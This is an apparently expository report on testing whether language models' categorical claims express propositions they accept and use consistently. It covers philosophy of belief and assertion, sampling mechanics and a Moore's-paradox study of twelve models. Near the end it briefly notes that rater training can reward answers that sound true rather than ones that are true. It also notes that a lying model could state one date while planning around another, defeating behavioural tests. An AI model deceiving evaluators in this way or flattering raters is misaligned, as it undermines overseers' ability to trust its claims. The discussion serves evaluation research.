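# Testing whether a language model's assertions are accepted propositions, and whether they are consistent

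## What accepting a proposition means and how it differs from confidence

Much of the text that people read from large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of plain declarative sentences. Suppose three people ask the same model what year Mexico and the United States signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo, which ended the Mexican–American War. The model tells the first person, correctly and without hedging, that the countries signed it in 1848. It tells the second that they probably signed it in 1848, but that the user should check. The third person mentions a school textbook that gives 1849, and the model answers, again without hedging, that the countries signed the treaty in 1849.

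These answers raise two questions. The first is whether the model treats what it states flatly as settled, so that it would also reason and act from it, or whether the flat tone is only a manner of writing. The second is whether the model accepts contradictory things in different conversations. The two flat sentences contradict each other, but the model accepts a contradiction only if it accepts both, and the wording alone does not establish that it accepts either. Philosophers developed most of the vocabulary for such questions with human speakers in mind.

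### Propositions, beliefs, credences and assertions

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as an English sentence and its Spanish translation do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* treats sentences as pieces of syntax that need interpretation, and propositions as already having meaning. Formal treatments usually define a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete specification of the features that matter in the context. The negation of a proposition is then the set of all the other worlds, and a set of propositions is consistent if at least one world belongs to every one of them. For example, the propositions that a particular signing of the treaty took place in 1848 and that it took place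 in 1849 are inconsistent, because no world belongs to both.

The distinction between sentences and propositions matters in practice because the same sentence can express different propositions. "The president is visiting Mexico" expresses one proposition this year and another in ten years, so two conversations can contain the same sentence without agreeing, or a sentence and its negation without contradicting each other. A known problem with the possible-worlds treatment is that logically equivalent sentences express the same proposition, although a person who has not noticed the equivalence may believe one and not the other. For that reason, some philosophers take sentences, rather than propositions, to be the objects of belief.

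To believe a proposition is to regard it as true. *The relationship between belief and credence* (Jackson, 2020) describes the standard picture, on which a person can believe a proposition, disbelieve it or withhold belief. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most theorists also hold that belief is produced by evidence, guides action and is treated as settled in deliberation. Below, saying that a model believes a proposition means that it takes the proposition to be true, and implies nothing about consciousness. Some philosophers doubt that models believe anything at all.

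Credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but with a credence of about 0.9999 in the first and only about 0.9 in the second.

Assertion is the act of putting a proposition forward as true. In Robert Stalnaker's influential account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, when the other participants go along with an assertion, its content joins the common ground, which is the information that everyone in the conversation takes for granted. The account does not require the speaker to believe what he asserts. *Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance* (Saget and Guyomard, 2008), a paper on the design of dialogue systems, gives an example. Laura returns to Berlin after two years and proposes lunch at "Chez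 Dominique". Tom knows that the restaurant has since changed its name, but he says "Ok" because the old name picks out the right place and the aim is to meet there.

The same sentence can therefore come from different attitudes. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten that may lie behind a person's statement that a chatbot is conscious, including strategic pretence, loyalty to a group, acceptance, ordinary belief and delusion. He separates practical commitment, the readiness to keep saying something, from epistemic commitment, the extent to which a person treats it as true in inference, judgement and decision. The company behind the companion chatbot Replika advertises a product that "cares" but notes on a subpage that it is not sentient. Peters classes this as practical commitment without epistemic commitment. He is writing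 about human speakers, but the same question arises in the treaty example, because a model may be very ready to output a sentence that plays no part in anything else it does.

### Cohen, Bratman and Stalnaker on acceptance

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made the contrast between belief and acceptance a topic in its own right, first in a 1989 article and then in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). He defines accepting that p as having or adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p", which means including p among one's premises for deciding what to do or think. Cohen treats belief as a passive disposition to feel that p is true, which comes in degrees, whereas acceptance is voluntary and all or nothing. He also holds that a person who accepts some premises is committed to accepting whatever he can see follows from them, while belief carries no such commitment.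 Keith Frankish's *Mind and Supermind* stresses the practical side of Cohen's definition, on which accepting something amounts to committing oneself to a policy of action.

In the same book, Cohen asked whether assertions express what speakers believe or what they accept. In his view, concessions, admissions and agreements show that saying p does not in general imply believing p. Someone who concedes a point commits to using it as a premise from then on, whether or not they believe it.

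Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context but not in another where it is just as relevant. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the example of a lawyer who is convinced by the evidence that her client is guilty. She accepts his innocence while trying the case, but drops that premise at brunch with friends. Belief does not normally work like that. Soter notes that it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the planet closest to the sun. (Some philosophers hold that human belief is fragmented and varies with context, but they do not suppose that people choose the variation.) On Soter's psychological account, the lawyer holds back the usual effects of her belief on reasoning and action, through mechanisms like those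 people use to regulate their emotions.

Stalnaker uses "accept" in the widest sense. In *Common Ground* (2002), to accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason and to ignore, at least for now, the possibility that it is false. The simplest reason is that one believes it, but one may also accept a proposition when simplifying an inquiry, presuming innocence for the sake of fairness, planning for a contingency or granting a point in an argument. Suppose Alice refers to "the man drinking a martini", and Bob knows the glass holds Perrier. If the drink is beside the point, Bob may accept the description for the purpose of the conversation, even though he believes it is false.

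These accounts of acceptance overlap but differ. Cohen and Bratman treat acceptance as a separate attitude that may or may not accompany belief, while Stalnaker treats belief as one form of acceptance. Stalnaker also counts an assumption made for the sake of argument as acceptance, whereas Bratman denies that acceptance in his sense is mere supposition or pretence. For Cohen, a person decides what to accept. This cannot be true of everything Stalnaker calls acceptance, because that includes belief and, on the usual view, nobody can believe at will.

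In this report, a language model accepts a proposition when it treats the proposition as settled and uses it as a premise in reasoning and action. Acceptance is all or nothing, as in Cohen, and can vary with context, as in Bratman. Context means everything in the input besides the question being tested: instructions, an assigned role, the earlier conversation, the language and the stakes. A model can also believe what it accepts, as in Stalnaker. The definition omits Cohen's requirement that acceptance be chosen, because it is hard to see what experiment could show that a model chose. A supposition made only for the duration of a proof doesn't count as acceptance, because the model doesn't act on it.

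Accepting contradictory propositions in different contexts can be reasonable. The lawyer who accepts her client's innocence in court and his guilt at brunch makes no mistake, because the courtroom gives her a reason to adopt the premise. Similarly, a model has a reason to give 1849 when it is playing a character who has the date wrong. The contradiction is harder to justify when the model gives 1849 in earnest because a user mentioned a textbook.

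### The Lockean thesis and its dualist rival

Belief, like acceptance, looks like a yes-or-no matter, while credence comes in degrees, and an obvious proposal for joining them is to draw a line on the scale. On the Lockean thesis, which Richard Foley named in 1993 after some remarks of John Locke's, an agent believes p if and only if its credence in p reaches a threshold s:

Bel(p) if and only if Pr(p) ≥ s, with ½ < s < 1.

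A strong version of the thesis sets one threshold for all rational agents and occasions, while a weaker version lets the threshold vary with the agent or the context. Where the threshold should lie is unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions 0.51 as a very permissive choice and 0.95 and 0.99 as stringent ones.

Defining belief as certainty, with a threshold of 1, would avoid an arbitrary line, but Roorda raised objections to this in 1995. A person may fully believe that Millard Fillmore was the 13th president of the United States and still be less sure of it than of the tautology that Fillmore either was or was not a president. If his credence were 1, he ought to accept a bet in which he wins a dollar if he is right and loses a million if he is wrong. He could also never change his mind, because under the standard rule for updating probabilities, no evidence of positive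 probability can lower a probability of 1.

Jackson separates two claims that are often called Lockean. The first, which she calls the threshold view, is the descriptive claim that belief simply is credence above a threshold. She reserves "Lockean thesis" for the normative claim that an agent ought to believe p if and only if it has a rational high credence in p. An agent that believes something it thinks improbable is irrational according to the Lockean thesis, but could not exist according to the threshold view.

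The main rival to the threshold view is belief-credence dualism, which holds that belief and credence are two attitudes and neither reduces to the other. Its supporters appeal partly to examples in which a person seems to have high credence in a proposition without believing it, such as the lottery and preface paradoxes. In Lara Buchak's example, a phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were sitting, and the owner knows nothing relevant except that men are ten times more likely to steal phones than women. The owner's credence that Jake took it should be about 0.91. Many philosophers think the owner should still not believe that Jake took it, because none of the evidence is about him in particular.

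In another kind of case, from Julia Staffel, someone draws marbles from a large jar and asks whether the last of two million draws will be black. After twenty draws, nineteen of them black, her credence is 0.95. After a million draws, 900,000 of them black, her credence is 0.90, though it is far harder to change. Staffel used the example against the idea that strength of belief is resistance to revision, but it also shows that a single number is a poor guide to whether an agent will stand by a claim under pressure.

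Dualism faces what Mark Kaplan called the Bayesian challenge. If beliefs support the same actions as credences, they are superfluous, and if they support different ones, the agent should follow its credences. Dualists reply that agents with limited capacities need beliefs to simplify their reasoning, because they can work from a few settled premises but cannot carry every small possibility of error through every step.

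These views differ on what a confidence score can show about a model's beliefs. Suppose the score measures the model's credence correctly. If the threshold view is true and the threshold s is fixed, a tester can determine whether the model believes a claim by comparing the score with s. If the threshold varies with the stakes, the tester also needs to know the threshold for the occasion, which the score does not contain. The normative Lockean thesis does not help, because it concerns what a rational agent would believe, and we cannot assume in advance that a model is rational. Under dualism, the score's value as evidence depends on how closely belief and credence are related. Jackson distinguishes a weak form, on which the two are separate but may go together in regular ways, from a strong form, on which an agent may believe p with a low credence in p. On the weak form, the score is evidence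 of belief once someone has checked it against an independent sign of belief, but on the strong form even a perfect measure of credence could mislead the tester about what the model believes.

All of these views concern belief, which is different from acceptance. Soter observes that accepting p entails no particular confidence that p is true. The lawyer can accept that her client is innocent even if her credence in that is 0.05. So even on the simplest threshold view, a high score shows at most that the model believes the claim. Only the model's behaviour in a given context, or its internal workings, could show whether it uses the claim as a premise there.

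### Acting as though certain

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Belardinelli, Toni and colleagues, 2023) treats belief as acceptance, and defines an agent as accepting p if it acts as though it were certain that p is true. The paper is about deception by AI systems, and this definition lets it attribute beliefs to a system without first settling what goes on inside it. The test compares what the agent does with what it would do if it observed whether p is true. The agent's actual choice is *a*, its choice on observing that p is true is *a*(p), and its choice on observing that p is false is *a*(not-p). The agent responds to p if *a*(p) and *a*(not-p) differ. If it responds to p and *a* equals *a*(p), it accepts p. If it does not respond to p, its behaviour does not show whether it accepts p.

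Suppose a program plans delivery routes, and p is the proposition that a certain bridge is open. Crossing the bridge takes 20 minutes and a detour takes 50, but a driver who finds the bridge closed and turns back needs 90 in total. The program sends the van over the bridge when it has a report that the bridge is open and by the detour when it has a report that the bridge is closed, so its choice depends on p. If it has no report and sends the van over the bridge, it accepts p for that delivery. If the customer is on the near side of the river, the route is the same either way, so that delivery doesn't show whether the program accepts p.

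The example also shows how weak a single test of this kind can be. Let *c* be the program's credence that the bridge is open, and suppose it minimises expected time. Crossing takes 20*c* + 90(1 − *c*) minutes on average, which is less than the detour's 50 when *c* exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. A program that is barely more confident than not therefore acts just like one that is certain. Now add a third option, a phone call that takes 5 minutes and reveals whether the bridge is open. A program that is certain never makes the call. An uncertain one does better to call first if *c* is between 1/6, or about 0.17, and 0.875. It should take the detour if *c* is lower and cross if *c* is higher. Higher stakes have a similar effect. Suppose the van is carrying an organ for transplant, so that finding the bridge closed is as bad as losing 1,090 minutes. Crossing then beats the detour only when *c* is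 above about 0.97. A program with a credence of 0.9 accepts that the bridge is open when it is delivering a parcel but not when it is delivering the organ. This is an instance of the relativity to context that Bratman describes, and it means that a test of acceptance has to include choices in which doubt would make a difference.

For a language model, most of the actions are further text. A tester could ask how many years passed between the treaty and California's admission to the Union in 1850. A model that accepts 1848 as the treaty's date should answer two, and a model that accepts 1849 should answer one. Asking in which century the countries signed the treaty would not show which date the model accepts, because both are in the nineteenth.

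### How a model produces a claim

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it.

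Usually the program samples the next token, which means drawing it at random according to the probabilities. Before the draw, a setting called temperature, *T*, sharpens or flattens the probabilities by replacing each probability *p* with *p*^(1/*T*) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model has written "signed the treaty in 184" and the only possible continuations are "8", with probability 0.8, and "9", with probability 0.2. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities don't change. At 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at 2 about 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches 0, the program picks the most likely token every time.

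A language model's output probabilities are probabilities of words. An answer about when an event happened can mention the year, the exact day or the president then in office. The probability of the underlying proposition is divided among all these wordings, so no single token's probability is the model's credence in that proposition.

Training shapes the probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text that includes correct dates, wrong dates, textbooks and novels. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks. This later training affects the content of the answers and also their manner, including how often the model hedges. If raters prefer crisp answers, the model may learn to answer without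 hedging, largely regardless of how settled the matter is.

The same prompt can thus yield different claims for ordinary reasons. With the probabilities above and a temperature of 1, about 20 of every 100 runs of an identical conversation would state flatly that the countries signed the treaty in 1849. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a different token early in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion. Even at temperature 0, rounding differences between runs can change the output. When a user repeats a prompt, the provider may also have changed the instructions it places before the conversation, or updated the model without renaming it.

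The 1849 in the third conversation has at least two possible explanations. The model may have a one-in-five chance of answering 1849 in every conversation, or the mention of the textbook may have changed the probabilities. Repeating each conversation a hundred times would distinguish these explanations. If 1849 appeared about twenty times both with and without the textbook, the textbook would have made no noticeable difference, and the contradiction between the two transcripts would be an accident of sampling. If it appeared ninety times with the textbook and twice without, the mention of the textbook would be responsible. The tester would still have to ask, in the conversation with the textbook, how many years passed before California's admission, and see whether the model answers one or two.

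## Whether a language model can assert or accept anything

Asking a model how many years separated the treaty from California's admission makes sense only if a model can accept a date. Several philosophers deny that language models assert anything, and some doubt that they believe anything. These doubts are separate because a speaker asserts something to an audience, which may require a social standing that a model lacks, whereas acceptance, as defined above, requires no audience. A model could therefore accept 1848 as the treaty's date without being able to assert it, just as the route-planning program accepted that the bridge was open without telling anyone.

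### Objections to machine assertion

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to state how things are, and only if the agents it interacts with can sanction it. They include the second requirement because they see assertion as a social practice governed by norms. A witness who asserts something false, for instance, can lose the court's trust or be charged with perjury. In their view, a model that has had only pretraining produces no outputs with a descriptive function. They think a model trained further for correctness or "groundedness" may produce such outputs, but that nobody can sanction it.

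The objection that nobody can sanction a language model depends on what counts as a sanction. A user who catches a mistake can give the answer a low rating, and developers may later use that rating to change the model. If changing later behaviour is enough, models can be sanctioned, but so can a kitchen scale that someone recalibrates. If the target must be able to recognise the blame and answer for what it said, current models probably can't be sanctioned, and the objection stands.

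Butlin and Viebahn also consider proxy assertion, in which people use an AI system to make assertions on their own behalf. When a bank's chatbot quotes an interest rate, the bank may be the one asserting it, and customers can hold the bank to it. The bank is then to blame if the rate is wrong, but we still don't know whether the model would use the same rate if a customer asked it to calculate the monthly payments.

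In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) reserves the word "assertion" for speech in which people pass on knowledge by giving their word, though he allows that in everyday use it covers almost any declarative statement. He argues that assertion in the narrow sense requires the ability to transmit knowledge as successful human assertions do. That ability requires being able to speak cooperatively in the sense of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. Cooperative speech in turn requires what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to take proper account of the other party's conversational goal and act accordingly. He concludes that present-day models cannot assert in this sense because they are incapable of discursive respect.

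Defenders of machine assertion can answer the simpler objection that assertion requires beliefs and intentions by calling the model's speech "quasi-assertion" and pointing out that people learn from it in the same way. For example, an announcement over an airport loudspeaker informs passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes it. Almotahari replies that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't do it either, and if it doesn't, it transmits knowledge differently from human assertion, perhaps as a reliable clock or a macaque's signal does.

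The argument depends most on the premise that models are incapable of discursive respect, which Almotahari defends indirectly. When people depend on each other's cooperation in a joint activity, one person's respect obliges the other to return it, since failing to do so would be free riding. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but a user who closes the browser tab while a model is still answering owes the model nothing. If models had discursive respect for their users, users would owe it to them in return. Users don't, so models don't have it. Almotahari's suggested explanation is that models cannot suffer the particular harm of being slighted.

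The explanation weakens the argument. If users owe a model nothing because it can't be harmed, they would owe it nothing even if it tracked their goals perfectly. The missing obligation would then be evidence that models can't be harmed. It wouldn't show whether they are disposed to get things right for the people who consult them. Almotahari would answer that a disposition that creates no obligation doesn't play the theoretical role of respect, and so isn't respect. That answer protects his conclusion about assertion, but it makes assertion depend on the speaker's moral standing, which has no bearing on whether a model uses 1848 as a premise. He himself says his reasoning is compatible with models having many propositional attitudes, including knowledge of the world.

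Others have tried to explain why chatbots seem to assert. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. The outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within the fiction, and people can still learn from them, as scientists learn from instruments. Some philosophers reject both this view and the idea that chatbots speak only as proxies. Drawing on how assertion develops in children, they classify chatbots' outputs as proto-assertions, which places chatbots at the edge of the practice of assertion. The choice between these views affects what a contradiction is. For a fictionalist, the flat sentences giving 1848 and 1849 contradict each other only inside the make-believe. If they are proto-assertions, they presumably have contents that really conflict, even if we can't hold the chatbot to them as we would an adult.

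### Truth as the standard of belief

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, observes that terms such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are, and he recommends that people repeatedly remind themselves how the systems work. Someone who says that a model believes the treaty dates from 1848 may then expect it to object to 1849 in a user's essay, as a historian would. That expectation has to be tested, because the word "believes" doesn't justify it.

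Shanahan's warning does not prove that models lack beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a "redescription fallacy", the mistake of inferring that models do nothing but predict tokens because developers pretrain them to predict tokens. The inference fails because developers train models further after pretraining, and because the objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system learned to do.

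*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes a more precise objection, which is that people can learn from something that knows nothing. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't know about the animals. Similarly, a model's ability to say that Paris is the capital of France doesn't show that it knows this. The objection therefore undercuts the argument that models have beliefs because they know things and whatever is known is also believed.

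They then assume, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states is a belief. In their view, belief differs from other representational states because its standard of correctness is truth. If a man falsely believes that he is the head chef of a French restaurant, his belief is defective for that reason alone, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen. Merely imagining it would not be defective just because it is false.

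A purely pretrained model has the task of matching the probabilities with which tokens follow one another in its training text, and its internal states are as they should be if they help with that task. If most of the text gave 1849 for the treaty, a state that represented the treaty as signed in 1849 would not be defective by the standard of that task, even if the date were wrong. The same applies to an elaborate internal picture of the world. If a simpler but false picture predicted the text more efficiently, it would suit the task better. Truth is useful to such a model, but it is not the standard its states have to meet, and Hofweber and colleagues conclude that none of those states is a belief.

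Hofweber and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to the chatbots people normally use, which developers have trained further on human ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthful answers, and truth can become part of the standard those states have to meet. They mention two other ways this could happen. A model may receive images from a camera, so that its states respond to how things are, or developers may pretrain it on text chosen for being true. The text has this effect only if its truth is part of the purpose of the training, not if most of it merely happens to be true.

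### When raters reward what sounds true

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may connect a model only with what the raters believe to be true. They don't resolve this question, but they note that a similar one arises about human perception, which may connect us only with how things appear.

The size of the problem depends on how the raters work. Suppose they judge answers to 1,000 factual questions and get 50 of them wrong. A model that always gives the true answer wins approval on 950, while one that always gives the answer the raters believe wins approval on all 1,000, so the reward favours matching the raters. The two models give the same answers to the 950 questions the raters get right, so a tester who used only those questions could not tell the models apart.

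Training of this kind may still make truth the standard, depending on how the raters judge answers. Suppose a rater looks up each date in an archive. If the United States and Mexico had signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo in 1849, she would have approved of "1849", so the truth of an answer helps to explain the reward even though she sometimes misreads a document. Schoolteachers make mistakes too, and nobody concludes that their pupils have no beliefs. But a rater who checks nothing and approves of whichever answer sounds most confident would have approved of a confident "1848" whenever the treaty was signed. The truth doesn't help to explain her ratings, so training on them gives the model's states no new connection with it.

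The reply is therefore strong for arithmetic that a program verifies, code that developers run, and dates that raters look up, but weak for questions that raters settle by tone or by their own prejudices. On this account, a single chatbot could have beliefs about multiplication but, on a disputed point of history, have only states that lead it to produce agreeable sentences.

The answer is more generous if functions come from designers' intentions as well as from the history of training. A badly made thermometer is still for measuring temperature, which is why its wrong readings are errors. Similarly, if developers meant the training to produce true answers, a false answer is an error even if every rater approved of it. Hofweber and colleagues rely on purpose in a similar way when they discuss text chosen for its truth. But an intention only establishes what counts as a mistake. It doesn't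 make the model's states track the facts or show what the model does with an answer after giving it.

The standard of correctness also determines whether a contradiction is a fault. Hofweber and colleagues call something irrational if it violates norms that apply to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if the norms don't apply to it, as with a toaster. They consider a purely pretrained model arational with respect to consistency, because its task is to match training text that is full of contradictions. It may be working correctly when it continues one document with 1848 and another with 1849. But if a chatbot trained for truthfulness has contradictory beliefs, at least one of them is false and so fails the standard that makes it a belief.

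### Beliefs, belief* and quasi-beliefs

Many philosophers take positions between denying that models have beliefs and treating them as ordinary believers. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question into whether models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They argue firmly that models have such representations. They cite, among other evidence, an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program that read only the model's internal activity could then classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for stable dispositions to act suggestive, especially the evidence from models playing games, but inconclusive. They therefore defend attributing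 beliefs to models without claiming that models have beliefs in full.

As Millière and Buckner note, it is hard to credit a model with stable belief-like states if its outputs change from prompt to prompt. This difficulty is unresolved, and it involves the same instability that a test for contradictions looks for. If a model answers 1848 to one wording of a question and 1849 to another, it may accept different dates in different contexts, or it may have no settled state behind either answer. Asking about California in each context would help to tell these possibilities apart.

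A more permissive view appeals to ordinary practice. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats people's everyday habit of attributing mental states to models as a reason, which evidence can defeat, to attribute undemanding states such as knowledge, belief and desire. It recommends much more caution about consciousness. Cappelen and Dever, whose view Millière and Buckner summarise, go further. They argue that we reliably recognise that a chatbot has answered a question, and that answering makes no sense without beliefs and intentions behind it, so our reason for attributing the answer is also a reason for attributing the beliefs and intentions.

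Schwitzgebel holds in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions. A person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Anyone who has the whole pattern robustly across many situations has the belief, regardless of the internal mechanism. Because some of these dispositions are to have conscious experiences, an entity with no experiences could at best be a borderline believer.

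Schwitzgebel introduces "belief*", which is belief without any conscious aspect, to avoid waiting for a verdict on machine consciousness. His conditions for a language model to have a belief* include consistently outputting the proposition, or text of similar content, when asked directly, and frequently doing so when the proposition is relevant to something else it is writing, such as when it supports an inference. Here, "belief" applied to models means something close to belief*. Acceptance can be narrower. If a model gives 1849 and reasons from it only when a user mentions the textbook, it accepts 1849 in that context but lacks the broad pattern needed for a belief*.

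In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to set aside the metaphysical question of whether a model really believes anything. A system quasi-believes a proposition if its behaviour can be interpreted, on an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes it. Some philosophers offer the same condition as a theory of what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new word, so that people can discuss what a model is likely to do without first deciding whether it has a mind. For example, programmers may want to know whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux or for Windows, since that affects which library functions it calls. Chalmers answers the objection that models are too inconsistent to interpret by saying that a core of consistency is enough, and that a model lacks quasi-beliefs in areas without one. It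 is easy to go from speaking only of quasi-beliefs to claiming that models have only quasi-beliefs, which is a substantive claim and needs an argument.

For Chalmers, the quasi-beliefs belong to the party a user talks to, which he identifies as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware. On that view, the conversation that produced 1848 and the one that produced 1849 involved two quasi-agents, and neither necessarily contradicted itself. A developer still has good reason to compare the two answers, because the same trained model produced both, but the comparison is more like finding that two people with the same education disagree than finding a contradiction in one mind.

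### Moore's paradox in language models

Language models may have learned a good deal about what assertion requires of a speaker, whatever they believe. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves can be true at once, because it can rain without the speaker believing it, but nobody can sensibly assert the whole sentence. The usual explanation is that asserting that it is raining represents the speaker as believing it, and the second half denies this.

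In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested whether 12 models grasp this, running each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Eleven have publicly available weights and come from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other is Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers attributed three kinds of sentence to a speaker called Robin, using 200 propositions such as "The side gate is closed". Moore's sentences ended with "but I don't believe that", the harmless ones with "but that's okay", and the contradictions with "but it isn't". The models judged whether what Robin said made sense. Overall they accepted the harmless sentences most often and the contradictions least often, with Moore's sentences in between, which is also how people rank them. Rewording the sentences made little difference overall, so the models were not just reacting to a familiar string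 of words.

The more telling test kept the words the same but changed what the speaker was doing with them. In one version, a teacher asks pupils to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment, and Robin's worksheet says that the side gate is closed. She can now say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" without sounding odd, because she is reading the first half aloud rather than asserting it. Acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 points for the harmless sentence. For "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half is not on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most of the models were evidently responding to the difference between reading and asserting, since the classroom setting changed acceptance much less for sentences that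 Robin was not reading.

Zheng and colleagues then asked where these judgements come from. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation in which a speaker chooses words to suit her situation and a listener works backwards from the words to the situation. Here a situation, or state, *s*, includes the facts, Robin's evidence, her belief and whether she is asserting. The speaker's probability of saying *u* in state *s* is

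S(*u* | *s*) ∝ A(*s*, *u*) / N(*u*),

where A is 1 if the norms of her speech act allow her to say *u* and 0 if they don't, and N(*u*) is the number of states in which *u* is literally true. Dividing by N favours the more informative remark. The listener's probability for a state is

L(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) S(*u* | *s*),

where P(*s*) is how likely the state was beforehand. If the speaker would never say *u* in some state, S is 0 there, and the listener should rule that state out however likely it was to begin with.

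Two rival norms of assertion give different values of A. The belief norm allows people to assert only what they believe, and the justification norm allows them to assert only what their evidence supports. The table applies both norms to "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that". The skywalk is safe in every row except the last.

| Robin's situation | Belief norm | Justification norm |
|---|---|---|
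| Has evidence that it is safe and believes it | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Has no evidence and no view | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Has evidence that it is safe but believes it is not | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Believes it is unsafe and reads "The skywalk is safe" aloud | Allowed, since she is not asserting | Allowed, since she is not asserting |

For this part, the researchers used 50 of the propositions and 12 states, which they assembled from the models' suggestions about why Robin might speak as she does. When asked what Robin would say in each state, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models described a speaker who follows the belief norm more closely than the justification norm. In the skywalk case, where Robin has seen the inspection results but can't believe them, the speaker they described would say that the skywalk is not safe, against her own evidence. The K2 models were a partial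 exception, because they agreed with the two norms equally well when reasoning was switched on.

The same models then played the listener, judging which states Robin might be in when she utters Moore's sentence. They mostly didn't base these judgements on the speaker they had just described. Without reasoning, they treated as possible 2% to 34% of the states in which their own speaker would never have said the sentence, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the range was 27% to 58%. The written reasoning suggests that the judgements came from somewhere else. When the sentence came without a context, the models rejected it in 70% of the reasoning traces by citing Moore's paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief, and in none did they work from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could assert. Haiku relied on the rule even where the context made the sentence acceptable,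 and rejected about half of the skywalk cases for that reason. Zheng and colleagues caution that such traces may not reflect the computation that produces the answer, but they are consistent with the mismatch between speaker and listener.

The study is limited to simple English sentences, and larger commercial models might do better. More importantly, it tests what models know about assertion, not whether their own claims express propositions they accept, since every judgement concerns Robin. A model could correctly explain why she shouldn't say "p, but I don't believe p" and still state a date that it doesn't use in its later answers. The paradox is also about belief, whereas on Cohen's view a concession commits the speaker to a premise rather than to a belief. The corresponding clash for a concession would be "The countries signed in 1848, but I won't rely on that", and Zheng and colleagues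 did not test sentences of that kind.

### What behaviour alone allows an evaluator to conclude

Suppose an evaluator has records of a hundred varied conversations in which a chatbot gives the date as 1848, works out that California joined the Union two years later, and corrects users who say 1849. Butlin and Viebahn, like Almotahari, would not count these records as a hundred assertions, but the evaluator may still call the chatbot a reliable source on the date. Hofweber and colleagues would want to know how the chatbot was trained before calling the state behind its answers a belief. Two chatbots could produce identical records, one after training that rewarded checked answers and the other after pretraining on text in which 1848 is the usual date.

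Schwitzgebel's position lets the evaluator conclude more, because it treats the records as good evidence of belief*. They would be evidence of full belief only for someone who also had grounds for thinking the chatbot conscious. Chalmers's definition lets the evaluator attribute quasi-beliefs, one conversation at a time. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open a question about dispositions to act. Steady behaviour of this kind is relevant to that question, but a hundred answers about a single date would hardly settle it.

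Philosophers also disagree about whether an evaluator would do better to examine the model's internal states. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think the methods that map internal states onto beliefs are too fragile to rely on alone, and that interpretation should be grounded in behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like, including that the model uses it.

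The evaluator can conclude that the chatbot accepts 1848 in the contexts tested without settling most of these disputes, because accepting a premise means using it, which requires neither consciousness nor the standing to be blamed. A fictionalist would object that the outputs are meaningless and so show acceptance only within the make-believe. An evaluator who rejects fictionalism must still allow for deception. Hofweber and colleagues, who define a model's credence by its tendency to answer yes rather than no, note that their method fails for a model that can lie. Such a model could answer 1848 every time while planning around 1849, and the evaluator could detect this only if the records included choices that depend on which date the model uses.

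## Separating categorical claims from hedges in a model's text

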